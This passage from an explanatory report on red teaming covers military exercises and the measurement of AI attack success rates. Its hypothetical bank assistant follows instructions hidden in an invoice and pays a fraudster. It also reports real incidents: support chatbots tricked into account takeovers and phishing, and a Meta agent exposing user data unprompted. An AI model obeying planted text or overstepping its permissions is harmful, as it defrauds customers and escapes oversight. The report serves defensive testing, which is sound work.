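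Kernan judged only two of the four main concepts ready to go forward. He held back effects-based operations and operational net assessment. His stated reason was that the methods and tools needed more work, but both were also among the concepts that Van Riper said the exercise had failed to test properly.

Kernan is right that the organizers had to continue, because sending thousands of people home after the first battle would have wasted their time and left many other parts of the experiment untried. But Van Riper is right that once the controllers decide which of Red's defenses survive, a Blue victory is no evidence that Blue could beat an enemy who adapts. The Defense Science Board, which had heard the Red commander's concerns, also concluded that the event was "more demonstration than experiment". The board understood that the organizers would record when and why they constrained Red.

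In his own report, Van Riper estimates how much each limit would affect the assessment. He rates the one-sided simulated news coverage as a minor problem and the loss of an independent enemy commander as a very significant one. He points out that Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have owned, and warns readers not to draw conclusions from its success in missile defense. He admits that his ratings are subjective, and he was hardly neutral, since he was the commander who had been overruled. Still, his list lets readers work out which conclusions are still supported.

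If testers obtain 40 undeserved refunds from a bank in the first hour of a two-week test, the bank can reasonably switch off the refund tool and ask them to spend the rest of the time on account records. But it can't then say that the refund tool withstood a two-week attack.

### Does organized dissent improve decisions?

The 2003 study recommends more red teaming, yet the Defense Science Board's chairman described the Pentagon's record with it as "mixed at best". The board's members drew on their own experience and on accounts from people who ran red teams, and reported that even they had rarely been given a clear objective when they served on one.

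The strongest example of such a red team is a Navy program, set up in the early 1970s, that looks for ways an enemy could find or threaten American ballistic missile submarines. It has had steady funding and access to details of the submarines. It answers to a senior official who can order changes but doesn't run the submarine program. It bases its assessments on physical principles, which makes them easier to check than a forecast of what a foreign leader will do. The program's long life shows that the Navy found it useful, but not how much safer it made the submarines.

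A missile defense project did good technical work but had less to show for it. Its organizers asked small groups of young officers and civilians, most with recent engineering degrees, to find ways around American defenses without classified information. The groups built countermeasures with commercial electronics and ordinary machine tools, and several worked in flight tests. After more than a dozen exercises, the board still couldn't tell whether they had much effect on the missile defense program.

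The board's historical cases are vivid but weak evidence. It counts the Cuban missile crisis as a success for organized dissent because President Kennedy had his brother Robert and his adviser Ted Sorensen draft an alternative reply to the Soviet leader, and then sent it. This was surely a sensible way to compare two options, but the board chose the case knowing that the crisis had ended peacefully, and nobody can test how the other reply would have turned out. The British ministry makes a similar leap when it suggests that red teaming could have led to better decisions before the Iraq war.

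Japan's war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942 is more instructive. In the board's account, the umpires ruled against the Japanese side and the officer in charge set their rulings aside. The U.S. Naval Institute (2002) says the umpires themselves canceled the sinking of several carriers to avoid offending their superiors. During the game, someone asked what the carriers would do if an American carrier force appeared on their flank. The answer was vague, and nobody prepared a response to the threat, which the carriers then met at Midway. Many officers left the game unhappy with the plan but kept quiet. The game had exposed the danger, so a cleverer red team would have been little help unless someone in command was willing to listen.

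Organized dissent can also make a decision worse. The board warns that harsh early criticism may kill a promising idea. The UK Ministry of Defence adds that planners may resent the red team, and that an unscrupulous boss may use it for a "hatchet job" on a project they already want to stop.

These cases show that a red team can draw the attention of the people in charge to a neglected danger, but not that organizations with red teams make better decisions on average. Showing that would require comparing similar projects with and without a red team, and counting the good ideas that reviewers stopped as well as the failures they prevented.

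Until then, the Air Force has a useful measure of success, which is whether its red team's data changes a development plan or a purchase. This is better than counting objections, though it measures the team's influence and not whether its advice was right.

### What an application team could copy

A company can challenge its assumptions without military leadership or a permanent unit. The UK Ministry of Defence now puts less weight on formal red teams because they take time to assemble and use up scarce staff. It wants ordinary teams to make quick criticism a habit in their work, for example by making sure everyone speaks once or asking someone to argue against the plan. *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming*, from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, also encourages readers to fit the size of the exercise to the problem.

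The bank could start with six people for an afternoon, before its engineers build the refund tool. Joint Forces Command gave the Defense Science Board the same advice about timing. It wanted red teams involved before people had staked large sums and their careers on a concept. Three of the six might be specialists in fraud, payments and language models, and the others could come from elsewhere in the bank, provided they are willing to ask basic questions. The team should report to an executive who can delay or cancel the tool, since a product manager with a launch date to meet has an incentive to accept it as it is.

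The most useful technique for them is probably the ministry's assumptions review. The group takes a written plan and marks every assumption, including those the author made without noticing. Words such as "typically" and "generally" are good clues. For each assumption, the group asks how confident it is and on what evidence, whether the assumption was once true but no longer is, when it might fail, and what the bank would have to change if it did. The group then rates the assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported.

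Suppose the bank's plan says that employees "generally" catch mistaken refunds within a day. The evidence comes from last year, when employees issued 50 refunds a day themselves. The assistant may issue 2,000 a day, and the plan adds no reviewers, so the group rates the assumption unsupported. The bank could hire more reviewers, limit the number of refunds a day or send every refund to an employee for approval. It might also find that a fixed rule could reverse mistaken fees without a language model.

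If the bank keeps the tool and adds reviewers, the technical testers can check whether those reviewers catch mistaken refunds within a day.

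## The case for treating red-team results as measurements

Suppose the bank's testers report that 12% of their attacks on the assistant succeeded, down from 30% before the last update. The bank can conclude that the assistant has become safer only if both percentages measure the same thing, and in AI red teaming they often don't.

### How much exercises differ

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six well-known exercises, among them the DEF CON contest and the tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, and surveyed 104 research papers. Some organizers were looking for a specific danger, such as a threat to national security, and others told testers to look for anything "harmful". Crowdworkers and contestants had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, while two companies kept testing for six or seven months before release. Most testers could only send the model messages, but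 some experts received versions without the usual safeguards.

Feffer and colleagues report that all six exercises revealed harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led a company to hold back its model. Companies published specific examples in only three cases, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether anybody had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues warn that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They object to people citing a loose, exploratory exercise as if it were a precise one, not to red teaming itself.

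They propose questions for anyone planning an exercise:

- **Before the test:** Which version of the system will the team attack, and with which safeguards? What weakness is the team looking for, and why that one? How much risk is acceptable? What would make the exercise a success, and could someone else repeat it? Who is on the team, and what might they overlook?
- **During the test:** How much time, computing power and access do testers have, and would a real attacker have the same? What instructions, methods and automated tools do they use?
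- **After the test:** Who sees the report, and what does the company withhold? What did the exercise cost? Who will fix the problems, and how will anyone check the fixes?

Acceptable risk is probably the hardest question for the bank. Before it sees any results, it has to decide how many undeserved refunds it can tolerate, or else whatever number the red team reports will tend to look acceptable.

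Since 2024, some researchers have become more open about how often their scoring goes wrong. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for example, gives the error rates of its automatic judge. Disclosure of what testers did has improved less. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and found that some organizers publish their full instructions, others withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

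### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical example to explain the problem. Suppose researchers compare three-year survival on the usual treatment with two-year survival on a new drug. A higher figure for the drug would not show that it is better, however many patients took part.

An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of some underlying probability. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the two probabilities are of the same kind, a condition the authors call conceptual coherence. Each test must also measure its probability accurately, which they call measurement validity. For the bank, this means that the tests before and after the update must share four things:

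- the harm concept, meaning the behavior that counts as a failure (an undeserved refund is a different failure from a rude reply);
- the attack population, meaning the whole range of attacks that the tested ones stand for;
- the number of tries that testers get at each goal;
- the scoring rule, meaning who or what decides that an attack worked, and where the cutoff lies.

A study can get the concept of harm wrong before it runs any attacks. Chu and colleagues assembled 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules. Chouldechova and colleagues read them and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it would not break the rules on any reasonable reading, but Chu and colleagues counted an answer as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues also judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy,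 while seven were borderline and two were clearly fine.

#### One try or fifty

If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

since (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that they all fail. An attack that works 2% of the time will work at least once in ten attempts about 18% of the time, and at least once in 50 attempts about 64% of the time. One tester could report 2% and another 64% for exactly the same weakness.

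The formula applies to one attack goal at a time, and applying it to an average over many goals can give the wrong result. Suppose the bank tests 100 goals and 2% of single attempts succeed. If every goal has the same 2% chance, testers who try each one 50 times will achieve about 64 of them. If two goals succeed every time and the other 98 never do, they will achieve only two, however long they keep trying. So the 50-try rate can't be worked out from the average single-try rate alone.

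Published comparisons have mixed up the success rate for a single try with the rate for the best of many tries. Huang and colleagues reported that their own attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an established rival on 31%. But their attack was scored on the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the rival was scored on a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

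They also ran a simple check that more studies should copy. They gave Llama 2, an older model from Meta, each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests 50 times without any jailbreak, using a high temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues had tried on this model scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have been achievable just by repeating the requests.

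Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature. They put 50 plainly harmful requests to Llama 2. None succeeded when the model answered each request once. When it answered each one 100 times, half the requests succeeded at least once, according to a judge model that checks whether a reply is specific and convincing. An author who read the replies put the figure closer to 42%.

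Changing the number of tries can even reverse a ranking. On another small model, an attack that keeps rewording the request beat one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 64% to 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then limited both to five replies per request, and the story attack won by 66% to 16%. They also cut the rewording attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of tries doesn't explain the whole reversal. They ran the experiment once, on small models, and don't claim the differences are statistically significant.

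Some studies, such as *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), divide successes by attempts instead of goals. That study counts a success only if four of five judges agree. Its strongest type of attack succeeded in 5.02% to 8.75% of attempts, depending on the model. A reader would learn almost nothing about which model is safer by comparing those figures with the 50% for Llama 2.

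The bank needs the many-try rate if it is worried about a thief, who can keep asking for a refund, and the single-try rate if it is worried about a customer who asks one question about a fee and believes the answer.

### Mistakes by judges

A person or a program has to decide whether each attack worked. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same attacks in several ways. One attack translates a harmful request into a language the model has seen little of, such as Zulu or Hmong. A program that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks. A judge model gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

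Matching stock phrases is a crude way to judge whether an attack succeeded, but newer judges also disagree with each other. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recently released judge models produced attack success rates about 30% apart on the same two target models.

The effect of a judge's errors on the reported rate is easy to calculate for single attempts:

reported rate = (share of real successes it catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

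Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which one of two equally safe systems looks much worse than the other, even though the judge scoring the attacks is about 80% accurate on both. Attacks succeed half the time on each system. On the first, the judge catches 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% of the successes and miscounts 16% of the failures, so the measured rate is 46%.

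False alarms matter most when attacks rarely succeed. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* misses 16.4% of hazardous replies and flags 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, a system that truly fails 5% of the time would appear to fail about 40% of the time. The benchmark's documentation therefore warns against treating its rates as precise, and the benchmark grades each system against a fixed reference scored by the same judge. The comparison helps if the judge makes similar mistakes on every system.

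An automated judge may raise more false alarms for one system than for another. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares AI agents with and without a memory of earlier work. A human checked the judge's verdicts on 855 pairs of replies and found 35 false alarms for agents without memory and 112 for agents with it. Relying on the judge alone would have exaggerated the danger of adding memory.

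Judges also don't always err in the same direction. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept spoken input, annotators checked 500 verdicts and found 43 false alarms and three misses. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then added something harmless, such as why the request was dangerous. Such a judge might penalize the bank's assistant for declining a refund and politely explaining the rules. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge missed harm in 26 of 270 replies and raised only ten false alarms. The bank therefore can't use another study's error rates to correct its own results. It has to check a sample of its own assistant's replies, and check again when the model changes.

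Human judges make mistakes as well. Researchers often measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Two safety experts who labeled those 270 replies reached 0.692. Two experts in *Say It Differently* (2025) reached 0.94 using a written rubric. The rubric may not be the reason, since the two pairs judged different material, but writing one takes little work. Even judges who agree can be wrong, because they can make the same mistakes.

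The bank can identify some failures without interpreting the assistant's reply. For example, its payment records show whether the refund tool paid out money without a matching charge. People still have to judge whether a reply to someone in debt was cruel.

### What testers are told to do

The attacks that testers try depend partly on their instructions. Of the 228 exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 38 used human testers and 190 were automated. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions:

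- their content: how narrowly they name the harm, how long they are, and whether they include examples and definitions;
- the testers: their expertise, their role and their incentives;
- the conditions: the target, the permitted actions, the time and budget, and whether everyone works at once;
- the results: the method of evaluation and the required format.

One exercise told people to make the AI "behave badly", while another gave them a named risk area with its own list of subcategories.

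To test whether such differences matter, the paper used five real instruction texts from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For example, a text at the lowest level might mention only physical harm, while the middle level named loss of life and the highest added one specific request.

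The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then played the tester and wrote 100 attacks from each version, which a standard procedure refined. The attacks were run against five models with openly available weights. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
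|---|---|
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The analysis used a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of success while allowing each target, kind of harm and original text to have its own baseline odds. All four features had statistically significant effects. Length had the strongest statistical support, and definitions only just passed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.042). More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm and harm to autonomy, and the recovery in the average success rate at the highest level of detail came entirely from psychological harm.

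In this analysis, a typical change of target model shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.31. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted them by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of original text by 1.16 beyond the effect of the measured features. The paper concludes that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of model. But the four features together explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and the whole analysis about 10%.

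#### The test with a frontier model

The results for an unnamed frontier model, one of the most advanced available, are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. When this model was added as a sixth target, the effects of all four features kept their direction and stayed significant or borderline. But it was so much harder to attack that the factor for a typical change of target rose from 1.31 to about 5.7. Instructions therefore mattered about as much as the choice of model only among the five weaker targets. On the frontier model alone, length had no significant effect (*p* = 0.328).

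When a version of the frontier model wrote the attacks instead, length and detail still mattered. Examples and definitions were not significant in the main test (*p* = 0.083 and 0.182), and became significant only in an analysis that did not allow each original text its own starting level. That allowance was dropped because examples and definitions never vary within a text, which makes their effects hard to separate from differences in the texts' starting levels. But for the same reason, the evidence on examples and definitions comes from five texts, not from thousands of attacks, and the apparent effect of examples may arise because the texts that include them are better written.

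#### Limits of simulated testers

The original texts were written for people, but no humans took part as testers. A person can ask the organizer what an instruction means, or ignore a bad suggestion. GLM-4.7-Flash sometimes lost track of the task entirely, and one of its first drafts of an attack asked the target to explain climate change. Simulations can't replace studies with people, according to the paper.

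Instructions that name different harms also lead to different attack goals, so a higher success rate may mean only that the goals were easier, a difficulty Chouldechova and colleagues would recognize. Feffer and colleagues accept this and treat the rate as a rough indicator. Their study gives the bank good reason to keep the instructions the same when it compares two versions of its assistant, and to disclose them with the result, though it doesn't show how to write the best instructions.

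### Discovery and estimation

The main objection to treating red-team results as measurements comes from Microsoft's testers. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) insist that red teaming "is not safety benchmarking", because new abilities can bring harms that no benchmark covers yet. In one operation that no existing benchmark would have prompted, the team talked a model into playing a scammer, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The resulting automated system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim.

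Scoring can also narrow what testers look for. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. If the bank pays its testers by success rate, they will have a strong incentive to repeat one reliable trick and not test the search function.

This is a good argument against scoring the search, but the failures a search finds can still be measured. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that much red teaming is meant only to show that a failure exists, and needs no percentage. Bullwinkel and colleagues took measurements themselves when they tested an image generator for gender bias, sending each prompt 50 times and labeling the people in the pictures by hand. They also recommend automated testing, partly because it helps estimate how likely a failure is. It therefore makes sense to separate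 finding failures from estimating how likely they are.

Discovery needs testers with varied backgrounds, broad instructions, and freedom to change plans when something looks odd. One success is enough, provided the testers record how they got it and a person confirms that it is real. They should log failed attempts too, but shouldn't calculate a success rate from the log, because they chose each attempt based on how the last one went.

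**Estimation**, unlike discovery, requires the team to fix the harm concept, the attack population, the number of tries, the scoring rule, and the system's version and settings before the test. If the team uses a judge model, it checks a sample of verdicts against human labels, separately for each version of the system and each type of attack. It also tests ordinary requests, with the same number of tries, to see how much the attack adds. It uses new attacks because some of the messages that worked during discovery succeeded by luck, and a test made up of those messages would exaggerate the rate.

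Suppose a tester discovers that the assistant sometimes pays an undeserved refund to a customer who claims that an employee already approved it. One such payment is enough to report the flaw. To estimate how often the trick works, the team writes 200 new messages that make the claim in different ways and sends each five times, in separate conversations from dummy accounts. A message counts as successful if the payment records show at least one refund without a matching charge. The team also sends the same messages with the claim removed.

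Suppose 60 of the 200 messages succeed, or 30%, compared with four when the claim is left out. After the bank updates the assistant, the team repeats the procedure and 24 succeed, or 12%. With 200 messages, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points on the 30% and a little under five on the 12%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The bank can now say that this trick works less often, but it has learned nothing about instructions hidden in a customer's documents. It should also withhold the 200 messages from the engineers who make the update, because a filter tuned to those exact messages could lower the rate without making the assistant any harder to fool.

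## What to test and which adversary to imitate

The 200 messages in the bank's refund test all imitate a customer who lies to get money. Other people can make the assistant fail too, and some of them mean no harm. Experts disagree about which of them a red team should imitate. Sinha and colleagues call imitating an adversary the defining feature of red teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's testers also imitate ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, raise the more basic question of who decides what counts as harm.

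### Whose behavior a test can reproduce

A malicious user has an account and a chat window, and can keep trying attacks for as long as the bank allows. Penetration testers know how such users work, but they need a colleague who understands how language models fail.

An outsider who plants content, like the sender of the two-cent transfer at Bunq, may never open the assistant. Vissers and Van hamme list other places where planted text could reach a bank's assistant, including merchant details, support messages, uploaded documents and staff notes about customers. Many of these fields were in use before the assistant, and nobody designed them to keep instructions out. Security testers are used to tracing untrusted data through a system. The threat intelligence that some European banks must buy for their more demanding tests can help identify who might plant such text.

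An insider already has access that an outsider would have to steal. An employee of the bank, for example, might alter a fee schedule so that the assistant refunds a friend's charges. Security teams have long studied insiders, but *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that most AI experts fail to consider them. One exception is Singapore's pilot of application testing, in which a testing firm tried to make a manufacturer's internal assistant disclose confidential designs.

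An ordinary user can get a harmful answer to an honest question. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a false statement by its support chatbot. Security and military methods are less helpful for finding such failures. A bank reviewing its assumptions might predict that people in debt will use its assistant, but it needs a debt adviser to judge which replies would make their situation worse. Microsoft's testers have played users who were grieving, wanted mental health advice or intended to harm themselves. They are working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines on which replies are acceptable and which are risky.

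The application may also overstep without an attacker prompting it. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions a report that an in-house AI agent at Meta exposed sensitive user data to people not authorized to see it. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that misaligned systems, which act against their developers' intentions, seemed to pose very little risk so far. That now looks too optimistic, although one incident can't show how often such failures happen.

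They also compare a misaligned agent to an insider threat. The comparison is useful for planning defenses, since both hold valid permissions and the bank can restrain both with narrow access, logs and a second approval for payments. It is less useful for planning a test, because a tester can play a dishonest clerk but can't play the assistant. The team instead has to give the assistant hundreds of routine tasks, including some it can't complete within the rules, and watch what it does.

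### A threat model for the bank's assistant

A threat model describes who might attack or misuse a system, what they want, what they can do and what they can reach. The one below assumes that the refund tool caps each payment at $20 but doesn't check for a matching charge, and that the input filter reads customers' messages but not their documents.

| Actor | Goal | Access | Route | Harm | Existing control | Priority |
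|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | Refunds that aren't owed | Own account and the chat | Repeats false claims until the assistant pays | Lost money | $20 cap | High |
| Outsider | Money or login details | Can send customers invoices and payments | Hides instructions in text the assistant will read | Lost money, customers deceived inside the bank's own app | None for documents | High |
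| Dishonest employee | Refunds for a friend, or a look at someone's records | Staff systems and fee schedules | Alters a document the assistant relies on | Lost money, loss of privacy | Logs of staff changes | Medium |
| Ordinary customer | A correct answer, or help with debt | Own account and the chat | Asks an honest question | Wrong fees, bad advice, distress | Employees take over hard cases | High |
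| The assistant itself | The task it was given | Search function and refund tool | Opens records or pays refunds that nobody requested | Loss of privacy, lost money | Permissions | Medium |
| Customer's own AI agent | An errand for the customer | Customer's login | Repeats requests, or passes on planted text | Unwanted payments, disputes over who is to blame | None | Low, review in three months |

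The problem in the last row is recent. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October 2026 that banks had detected such agents working in customers' accounts.

The priorities are judgments, so the bank should record its reasons for them. The outsider ranks high because the attack costs a few cents and no control covers it. The employee ranks lower because the bank already watches its staff, but would move up if one person acting alone could change the system prompt. Ordinary customers rank high because there are so many of them. If the assistant answers 50,000 questions a day and misstates a fee in one reply in 1,000, it gives customers 50 wrong fees a day without anyone attacking it.

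Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start with a possible harm and work backward to the ways it could happen, which they found produces more useful results than starting from a favorite attack. It also helps to consider what the model can do. A small model that can't decode a message is unlikely to follow it, so testing it with encoded instructions would waste time. A larger model that follows instructions better is more useful to customers but may also be easier to jailbreak.

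### How a model-only test would miss a wrongful refund

Suppose the model's request to the refund tool includes the number of the account to pay. A fraudster sends a customer an invoice with an instruction in the small print to treat the customer's monthly fee as a mistake and refund it to the fraudster's account. When the customer asks what the invoice is for, the assistant explains it correctly but also follows the instruction, and the bank pays the fraudster $20.

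Testers who had only the model might type the instruction into the chat themselves. The model might well refuse, because a customer who openly asks for a payment to a stranger looks suspicious, and the team would record a success for the bank. If they pasted in the whole invoice, the model might compose a refund request, but they would see only text on a screen. They couldn't tell whether any money would move, because that depends on facts outside the model:

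- whether an outsider can get text into the customer's records;
- whether the search function retrieves that text in answer to an ordinary question;
- whether any filter reads documents as well as messages;
- whether the tool checks the charge and the recipient before it pays.

A test of the whole application needs only two dummy accounts. One tester sends the invoice, another asks the application about it, and then they check the payment records. They repeat this many times, as they would for any intermittent fault.

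Another test takes less work because it leaves out the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that teams must assume a model will produce arbitrary output if it receives untrusted input. The bank's testers can therefore write the worst refund request the model could produce and send it directly to the tool. If the tool issues the refund, the bank has a flaw to fix, regardless of how well the model behaves.

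Checking each stage separately also shows where a failure began. One application in Singapore's pilot summarized medical reports for Changi General Hospital and recommended follow-up care. The testers first compared its final recommendation with an expert's. They then checked the facts the model had extracted from the reports, and ran those facts through the fixed decision tree in the medical guidelines. AI Verify Foundation (2025) notes that checking each stage takes more effort and so suits high-stakes uses best. At the bank, testers could record which documents the search function opened, what request the model sent and what the tool paid.

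### Evidence for simple attacks on whole systems

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. A gradient-based attack uses a model's internal mathematics to calculate an input that produces the output the attacker wants. It takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide.

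One basic technique worked on a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused text requests for help with illegal activities, but it often complied when the testers put the same kind of request on top of a picture. In another operation, the testers combined several weaknesses. They got an application to reveal some of its internal functions, used planted instructions to make it write a script that called those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data. Each step would have looked minor in a test of one component.

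This is one company's experience with its own products, and the paper doesn't give success rates for each technique, so outsiders can't check what it means by "often". But earlier research on other kinds of AI points the same way. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that relied on gradients. They then examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about, some 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a smaller set examined by hand, the attackers had used old tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

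Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to describe the whole system and to include the attacker's labor. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning, and only three of those gave a cost in dollars. Most measured the attacker's effort by the number of queries sent. A 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector suggests that query counts are a poor measure of effort. The winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first.

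Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)", and that caution is still appropriate. A victim may never learn how an attacker designed an attack, so the absence of such cases from a database is weak evidence that they don't occur. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding for network intrusion, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no new search. Sinha and colleagues point out that attackers already use AI to automate parts of their work, so an attack that was too laborious in 2022 may be practical now.

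#### Incidents in 2026

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to change the email address on them. The targets included Sephora and the Obama White House. According to Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026), the support system sent password resets without verifying the email address, and attackers may have compromised 20,225 accounts. Krebs on Security's *Hackers Used Meta's AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (2026) adds that even a one-time code sent by text message would probably have stopped the attackers. A better-behaved model might have refused some of these requests, but the ordinary software behind it should have verified the email address.

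Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how Inti De Ceukelaire, a researcher at the security company Intigriti, spent a few weekends testing support chatbots by hand and earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties. Some of the chatbots could email customers a transcript of their conversation. He found that he could use this feature to send someone else a phishing message from the company's own address.

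The most relevant case for the bank is Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026). The firm's testers found that text from a third party could let an attacker take over a customer's session in a business bank's live assistant. The weakness was an old kind of web flaw, and the testers saw the first sign of it within two minutes. When they reported it, that bank first replied that users could only harm themselves this way. It had considered malicious users but overlooked outsiders. The testers explained this, and the bank fixed the flaw two days after the original report.

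People only hear about incidents that somebody noticed, and simple attacks are probably easier to notice than sophisticated ones. These cases are a good reason to try simple attacks on the whole application first, but they don't show that a bank can ignore skilled attackers.

### The case against starting from an attacker

In Singapore's pilot, the companies that ran the applications chose the risks that mattered most to them, and most were not thinking mainly about attackers. Inaccurate or unreliable output was a concern for 15 of the 17 applications, breaches of regulation and unsafe content for nine each, and security and improper disclosure of data for three each. Twelve of the applications served employees and only five served the public, which may partly explain the gap. AI Verify Foundation didn't ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows what companies worried about but not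 what went wrong.

Gillespie and colleagues object more broadly to leaving these choices to the company. Many social media platforms first relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge which posts were harmful. Those employees often underestimated the harm to women, marginalized racial and ethnic groups, and people who faced stigma because of their sexuality or gender. AI companies also tend to decide internally what counts as harmful, and they rarely explain how.

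An attacker-centered scope can make this worse, because a list ranked by what a thief could gain leaves out the customer who gets worse advice because their English is imperfect. Bullwinkel and colleagues, despite their security background, share some of this concern. They say most AI safety research assumes an attacker and overlooks accidental failures. They think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who didn't try to get it.

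The essay by Gillespie and colleagues is not an empirical study, and they acknowledge that nobody knows clearly which harms companies neglect, partly because outsiders can rarely study commercial red teams. Their comparison with social media is plausible, but it doesn't show which groups an AI application will serve badly. In one reassuring case, Microsoft tested a model whose safety training was entirely in English and found that its refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. It is still unknown whether they would carry over to languages with much less training data.

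Security specialists can reply that a team can't test thoroughly if it tests for everything. Many of the companies and testers in Singapore's pilot spent a total of 50 to 100 hours on an application. If the bank lists six actors, 40 harms and five languages, there are 1,200 combinations, and 100 hours would allow five minutes for each. Finding rare failures takes far longer. To have a 99.99% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts. A contributor to the pilot's report puts the number at about 10,000, but that many prompts would give only a 63% chance.

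Limited time is a good reason for keeping the list of harms short, but not for drawing it up from the attacker's point of view. The bank could ask debt advisers, customers and complaints staff which failures would hurt people most, list those alongside the thief's options, and only then shorten the list. If it has 100 hours, it might spend 60 on planted instructions and the refund tool, and 40 on conversations with customers in debt. The two parts would need different testers and definitions of failure, so it would be better to run them as separate exercises.

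### What a scope document should list

The scope document records these choices before the test begins, so that a reader can later compare the results with what the team set out to examine. It should state:

- the version of the application, and which of its parts the team will test, including filters, tools, permissions and the employees who review its work;
- the actors the team will imitate, and the access each one starts with;
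- the harms in order of priority, who set that order, and whom they consulted;
- what the application must never do, and what counts as a failure for each harm;
- the languages and groups of customers the test will cover;
- roughly how many hours each actor and harm will get;
- what the team left out, why, who made that decision, and whether another test covers it.

Companies have the most reason to skip the last item, since it shows readers where nobody has looked. The report on Singapore's pilot offers a precedent by counting the risks that companies tested separately from those they rated as high priority but didn't test during the pilot.

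For the bank, one entry might read, "We did not test attacks by dishonest employees because we lacked time. Internal audit reviewed staff access in March. Nobody has checked whether an altered fee schedule would change the refunds the assistant pays." A regulator who reads this knows what to ask for next. Without the entry, they might assume the team had tried this attack and failed.

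## Who should test, and how independent they must be

A regulator can learn from a scope document what the bank's testers looked for, but also needs to know who they were. When testers report nothing serious, they may have gone easy on the assistant because they work alongside the engineers who built it, or they may have missed problems because they came from an outside firm that had only ten days and could use only the chat interface.

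### What in-house teams do better

The bank's own testers can start before the system is built. They can read a draft of the system prompt, check which folders the search function will open, and object to a refund tool without a daily limit while the tool is still being designed. An outside firm usually arrives after the bank has set a launch date.

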